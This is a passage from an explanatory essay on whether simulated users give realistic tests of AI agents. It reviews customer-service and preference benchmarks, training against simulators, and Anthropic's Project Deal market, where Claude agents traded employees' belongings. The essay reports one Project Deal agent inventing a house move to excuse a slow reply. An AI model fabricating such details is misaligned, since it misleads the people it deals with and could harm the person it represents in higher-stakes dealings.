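Wu and colleagues went further to stop their simulator from giving preferences away, and left them out of its prompt altogether. GPT-5.4 wrote the preferences in advance, each with a ready-made answer. During a conversation:

1. One model checks whether the agent's message asks about a lasting preference.
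2. If it does, a second model looks for a match among the user's hidden preferences.
3. GPT-5.4, playing the user, writes a reply with a placeholder where the answer belongs.
4. A program replaces the placeholder with the ready-made answer or, if nothing matched, with a stock phrase saying that the user has no strong preference.

Later, another program checks whether the agent's first relevant decision is the one the preference requires.

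### Preferences that never change

In both designs, the simulated user's preferences exist before the agent asks about them, and the wording of a question can't change them. Real people often form a preference only when asked, and it often depends on how the question is worded. Ana, for example, chose the nonstop flight at $120 extra but named $60 as her limit. A simulated Ana whose profile values the nonstop at $80 extra would turn it down at $120 and, if asked for her limit, say $80. An agent that asked the simulated Ana one question would therefore look as accurate as an agent that asked in two formats, and would finish sooner.

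The profile also protects a simulated user from the agent's influence. If an agent suggests $100 first, a real person may adopt that figure, but the simulated Ana still has $80 in her prompt. She can also check the agent's summary of her views against her profile, whereas real people often don't correct a wrong summary. Leading questions and careless summaries therefore hurt an agent's results less in these tests than they would in real use.

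Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may conflict, change or depend on context, so there may be no single correct answer. Simulated users' profiles may also not resemble those of real people. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write profiles of invented people. One of the researchers checked 100 of the 284 preferences and found eight that did not settle which decision was right. This checked the benchmark's internal logic, but not whether anyone has such preferences. Drossman and colleagues chose a schedule first, then wrote a formula that made it the best one. An agent could become very good at recovering profiles like these without getting any better at learning what a real person wants.

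### Customer service with people and simulators

The most direct comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. A language model usually plays the customer, following written instructions about what to ask for, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people playing the customer, who together completed each of the 165 tasks three times.

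The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate than people did. They were also easier to deal with:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contained a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
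| Proposed a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the agent asked the customer for a name and ZIP code, plus an order number if available. A real person typed only the name and ZIP code. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested what to do next.

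People's lower success rate may not be entirely the agent's fault. The participants were following a script too, and anyone who overlooked one of its requests could fail the task, whereas a real customer would know what she wanted. But Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not played their part well enough, which may have removed some of the most difficult customers. The true gap could therefore be smaller or larger than 14 points.

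*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. It attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. With simulators, it attributed 40% to the user and 49% to the agent. A developer who tested only with simulators would therefore spend time on the agent's execution errors and see less of the misunderstandings that arise with people.

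Their main experiment used 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people for most of nine groups, six in the United States and one each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with a simulator was 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%, which looks like close agreement, but the rates for particular tasks were often far apart:

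| Tasks on which the agent's success rate with the simulator was | Success rate with Americans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

So simulated users are not always easier to satisfy than real ones. Part of the first difference probably arises because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated attempts at each. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a second round of simulated attempts would also have produced some successes.

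The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with one simulated customer does not reveal. The simulator was less accurate for the first group, with an average error of 20.3 points across levels of difficulty, compared with 11.7 for the second.

### Ratings from people and models

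Some tests also have a language model judge how well the agent did. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations that people had rated in Zhou and colleagues' study, its scores for how human-like the agent was were 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale. It also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again. The results of the program that checks the database differed from people's judgments too. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes.

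Simulators do better at comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants. The study compared the model's average ratings with people's for 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the user, including their knowledge, writing style and message length.

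Those profiles came from the same conversations the simulators were meant to match, so they contained information a developer would not have about a new user. The correlations also concern averages, but when two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases. A simulator could therefore rank the assistants correctly for people in general without predicting which one would suit a particular user.

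### Training against a simulator

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, which then adapt to whatever the simulator does. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots.

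Practising with the first simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, according to language model judges. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the first simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so the 20-point gain did not carry over to real users. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

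An easier test, pairing the first assistant with a simulator it hadn't trained with, would have given some warning. It scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. An agent that does well with only one simulator may have learned that simulator's habits.

### Making simulators more realistic

Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person made it resemble people less overall in a test by Zhou and colleagues on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration when things went wrong. Its score for overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer.

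Fine-tuning on real conversations gives mixed results. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), by Tarek Naous and colleagues, introduced UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write the user's side of a chat. It scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for one group of people compared with another. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Relative to other simulators, it did much better in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), by Mehri, Laban and colleagues, which compared 24 simulators with real users asking a chatbot for help with coding or writing. The study sorted conversations into 500 kinds of user behaviour and measured how much their distribution differed between real and simulated users. For writing, the difference was 0.020 between two sets of real users,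 0.411 for UserLM-8b and at least 0.466 for every other simulator.

UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The two results are still compatible, because a model trained on chats can learn how people chat without learning to follow a detailed customer service script. Mehri and colleagues also found that combining two simulators that behave differently came closer to the range of real users' behaviour than using either one alone.

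A more recent paper, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), improves the description that the simulator works from. A language model first describes the user's task and general behaviour from a real conversation. A simulator then acts out the description, a judge compares the result with the original conversation, and the model revises the description to correct the differences. GPT-5.4 mini rated the resemblance at 3.41 out of 10 before any revision, 4.93 after one round and 6.10 after ten.

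Because ten rounds of simulation take a lot of computation, the researchers also trained a small model to write the improved description directly. Simulators resembled the users more closely with its descriptions than with GPT-5.5's, including on tasks outside the original conversation. However, 200 of the 700 test conversations came from datasets of simulated users. A language model judged the results, and the researchers checked its judgments against human preferences.

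This method makes a simulator talk more like a particular person, but the description it follows is still a fixed text. Mehri and colleagues counted it as a failure when simulators strayed from the description, and they also reported the best of three attempts. Ana's answers about the nonstop flight vary with how the agent asks, and random lapses like these would not reproduce that inconsistency.

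*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could reproduce 30 findings from published studies of security and privacy. One of those studies showed an effect of context on choice, in which people offered a swap tended to keep whichever gift card they started with, either an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card that tracked their purchases. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Telling the models to reason with limited attention and to weigh privacy against other benefits improved the results, and some scores on behaviour exceeded 95.

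Those high scores are less impressive than they look. The formula for behaviour gives a model 50 if it shows no effect, and more points for a larger effect. If 70% of simulated people disclosed something in one condition and 50% in the other, the score would be 54. A score above 95 requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other, so the prompts may have produced caricatures of human behaviour. Each simulated person also answered only once, so the benchmark cannot show whether one person's answers change as a real person's do.

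### Where simulators are useful

Simulated users cost much less than real ones. Drossman and colleagues ran 3,488 simulated conversations for $800, or about 23 cents each, while Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 on 909 conversations with people, or about $11 each. Simulated tests are also easier to repeat. A developer can test a new model with the same 436 simulated stakeholders, whereas the people from an earlier study may be unavailable or may have learned from taking part. Simulation also lets developers test an agent without its mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong booking, harming real users.

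The biggest advantage of simulated users is that researchers already know what they prefer. If an agent books a flight that a real user dislikes, it may be hard to tell whether the agent failed to ask, misunderstood the user or ignored what it knew. With a simulated user, researchers can give the agent the hidden preference and see whether it then decides correctly. Using this test, Wu and colleagues found that their agents' main difficulty was finding out preferences, not acting on them. Human studies rarely allow this test because nobody has a written record of what the participants really want.

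A simulated test can show whether an agent can find and use a stable preference that the user reports honestly, and which of two designs does this better with a given simulator. It cannot show how often the agent would satisfy real users, or whether asking in another way would have changed the preference it recorded. A poor result is also inconclusive, since real users may volunteer things that a simulator's rules keep hidden.

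Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents widely, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Using several simulators also helps, because the choice of simulator affects the result. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the same agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

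Developers could also build some inconsistency into the profile, such as Ana's conflicting answers about the nonstop. The agent would then have no single correct figure to recover, so the test would have to reward it for noticing the conflict. That would at least penalise agents that stop after one question. But it would test only the kinds of inconsistency the designer thought to include, and people acting on their own preferences with their own money may be inconsistent in other ways.

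## Project Deal and its short intake interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. *Project Deal*, which the company published in April 2026, describes how Claude interviewed the employees and then bought and sold their belongings for them. Unlike simulated users, these participants had to live with the agent's mistakes. The drawback is that nobody had recorded what they would have chosen for themselves.

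### A market without its principals

Each interview lasted less than ten minutes. Claude asked employees what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Every agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, each employee received a gift card for $100 plus whatever their agent had earned, minus whatever it had spent.

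The agents traded in Slack, the messaging program the company uses. A script gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents could not consult the people they represented, and those people could not step in. Anthropic notes that it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran the market four times from the same interviews. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four runs, an all-Opus one, was real. Participants rated the results of all four before they learned this, and then exchanged the goods.

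In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for a service like this. But they were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents and were spending its money, so other people might be less interested.

Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with a deal that badly favoured the buyer at one end and a deal that badly favoured the seller at the other. The average was close to 4, but this doesn't show that most deals were fair, because ten deals very unfair to the buyer and ten equally unfair to the seller would also average 4.

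### From the interview to the deal

Some of what people said in the interviews had a visible effect on the trading:

| What participants told Claude | What happened in the market |
|---|---|
| How much they wanted for their items | Items with higher asking prices sold for more |
| To talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck | The agent wrote its listings and offers that way |
| To buy itself a gift for under $5 | The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and got them |
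| To bargain hard | No significant effect on sales or prices |

Sellers who had asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, only about $1 of the difference remained, which could easily be chance. An agent can use an asking price directly, but it has to work out how to follow an instruction to "negotiate hard". These sellers may also have named higher prices because their goods were better.

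The experiment is weaker evidence that instructions to bargain hard make no difference. Buyers who gave such instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having the stronger model. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the others in ways that affected their deals.

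*Project Deal* acknowledges some tension with an earlier experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people wrote the instructions for their negotiating agents. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), outcomes in that experiment varied more between agents than between people negotiating for themselves. This suggests that differences between people affected the deals through the instructions they wrote.

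Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, gives better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and had agents trade the books. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The instructions may still have had some effect, since agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Financial Times story. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that everyone would get one.

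Agents sometimes made up details that the interview had not supplied. One agent in *Project Deal*, while arranging for the person it represented to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed an invented move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and the invention did no harm, but it could have done so in dealings with a landlord or an insurer.

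### The second snowboard

One participant came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had arrived at such an accurate model of his taste. If a researcher had shown him several snowboards and asked which he liked best, the agent might well have predicted his answer. As a purchase, though, it was close to pointless, because the value of buying something depends on what the buyer already has:

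value of buying = value of his belongings with the new item − value of his belongings without it

The agent had a good estimate of how much he would like the snowboard, but it lacked the information that he already owned one. He could already go snowboarding, so a second board added little beyond a spare.

The agent needed to ask him whether he already had one. More questions about his taste would not have helped, and might have made it more confident in the purchase. It could also have asked him to approve the purchase, if the rules had allowed it. Ana's agent could make the same mistake by buying her a pass to an airport lounge that her credit card already gets her into. Most tests of digital twins would not detect this error, because they measure what people think of a product, not whether they need another.

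The snowboard was only one purchase, so it does not show how often the agents lacked a crucial fact. It also does not show that they usually judged taste well, because people are more likely to remember a match this striking than an ordinary mismatch.

### Worse prices, similar ratings

Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in two of the runs, it could compare what Opus and Haiku achieved for their principals:

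| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer negotiations, also found that weaker agents lost money to stronger ones.

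Participants' ratings hardly reflected the difference. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

To see how easily chance could produce this split, suppose that each person was equally likely to prefer either run. The probability that at least 17 of the 28 would prefer Opus is

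P = [C(28,17) + C(28,18) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ = 0.172

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 28. A split at least this uneven in either direction is twice as likely, at 0.345. It would happen about one time in three even if the model made no difference to people's rankings.

People may still have noticed some difference between the runs, but the experiment was too small to tell. With 28 people, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if 70% of all such users preferred their Opus run, an experiment of this size would reach that threshold only about half the time.

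Participants might not have noticed much because the losses were small. A typical participant took part in five or six deals per run, so losing about $2.50 on each comes to roughly $14. The runs also produced different sets of goods, and someone who got a book she really wanted in the Haiku run could reasonably rank that run first despite the worse prices. In ordinary use she would see only one outcome, so she would have even less evidence of a loss.

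Prices do not measure how well an agent knows the person it represents either. Opus and Haiku worked from the same interviews, and an agent needs no special knowledge of a seller to know he would prefer $65 to $38. The price gap mainly reflects bargaining skill. A person could therefore be satisfied with an agent that bargains badly, or with one that bargains well over things she didn't particularly want.

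### Satisfaction after a longer interview

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), a study of household energy, more directly compared how satisfied people were with an agent and how accurate it was. Twelve people in the UK helped write descriptions of themselves for an agent to use. In interviews scheduled for an hour, they corrected a first draft, answered three questions about energy policy and services, and saw how their agent answered the same questions. If the answers differed too much, Fell revised the description and tried again. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

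Fell then gave people and agents new scenarios to answer separately. Agreement on whether to support or oppose a proposal ranged from almost none for some participants to complete for others. The agents always took a side, while people were sometimes neutral. One proposal was to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against. People worried about needing the car urgently, which the interviews had not covered.

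The participants could not have discovered this pattern because they never saw the results of the second test. In the first, they had watched their agent improve until its answers looked right. Some also came to prefer the agent's answer to their own. Fell argues that taking part in the design can itself make people trust the agent too much, partly because they, like Forer's students, accept general descriptions as personal ones. He also cautions that people's views on such unfamiliar subjects can change, so the second survey is not a fixed standard of truth. The study illustrates the problem, but 12 participants are too few to measure how common it is.

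People can also underrate help that works. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. An AI system could advise them, comment on their own proposals, or trade for them. The researchers assigned each player's values for the chips, so the AI did not have to learn what anyone wanted. More participants preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate that traded for them (19%), but groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. People often changed or ignored the adviser's proposals, which were better on average than their own.

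### What people would have chosen themselves

*Project Deal* did not measure what each person would have bought or sold without an agent. To find out, Anthropic could have shown participants the listings before the market opened and asked what they would pay for each item. It could also have run one market in which people traded for themselves, although they might have found different bargains for reasons unrelated to taste. All four runs used the interviews, so the results do not show how much the interviews helped. A comparison with agents that had only the list of items for sale, and no information about what their principals liked, would help measure this.

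Two later experiments did compare agents' choices with those of the people they represented. In *Project Swap*, participants ranked ten books, and their agents had to predict the ranking after a five-minute chat. In the other, Ellis and Huang had agents choose between lotteries for 267 people, whose pay depended partly on those choices. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5, worked either from instructions the person had written or from 13 of the person's earlier choices. People then faced the same choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use their answers to score the agents.

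| | What the agent had | Agreement with the person | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Swap* | A five-minute chat | 61% of pairs of books | 50% by chance |
| Ellis and Huang | Written instructions | 71% of choices | 65% with no information |
| Ellis and Huang | 13 past choices | 74% of choices | 65% with no information |

Ten books can be paired in 45 ways. The agents in *Project Swap* put about 27 of these pairs in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for a random ranking. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But a ranking by general popularity might also beat chance, and in the lottery experiment, agents with written instructions did only six points better than agents with no information.

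In *Project Swap*, the markets fell short of what they could have achieved mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because they traded badly. Making the agents better negotiators will not supply that information. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, leave open which kinds of data would best capture what a user wants. For lotteries, agents did better with people's past choices than with instructions people wrote. But agents that used descriptions of people's preferences, which Claude wrote from those same choices, were right 73% of the time, almost as often as with the choices themselves.

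An agent whose individual choices are plausible may still produce a collection that the person would not have put together. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people pick 10 to 15 items each from catalogues of 150 films, books and podcasts. Agents then picked the same number for them. Agents with no information about the person chose much more popular titles than people did. Personalised agents, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, chose titles that were less popular than people's picks but more similar to each other. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely to get unusual selections from these agents. The agents were better at matching unusual tastes when they had seen the person's other picks from the same catalogue.

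The selections became narrower when the agents picked items one at a time, as the agents in *Project Deal* did. Agents can also converge on the same products. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), shopping agents modelled on individual participants made duplicate selections 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the participants themselves. In a second-hand market, where most items are one of a kind, several agents could end up bidding for the same item while others that someone would have liked go unsold.

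The stakes in *Project Deal* were too low to show how people would react to a serious mistake. The median item cost $12, the traders were colleagues, and at least one participant told Claude that seeming nice mattered more than haggling. Ana will care much more about what her agent failed to ask if it spends $900 on a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong weekend than if it buys an unwanted book she can give away.
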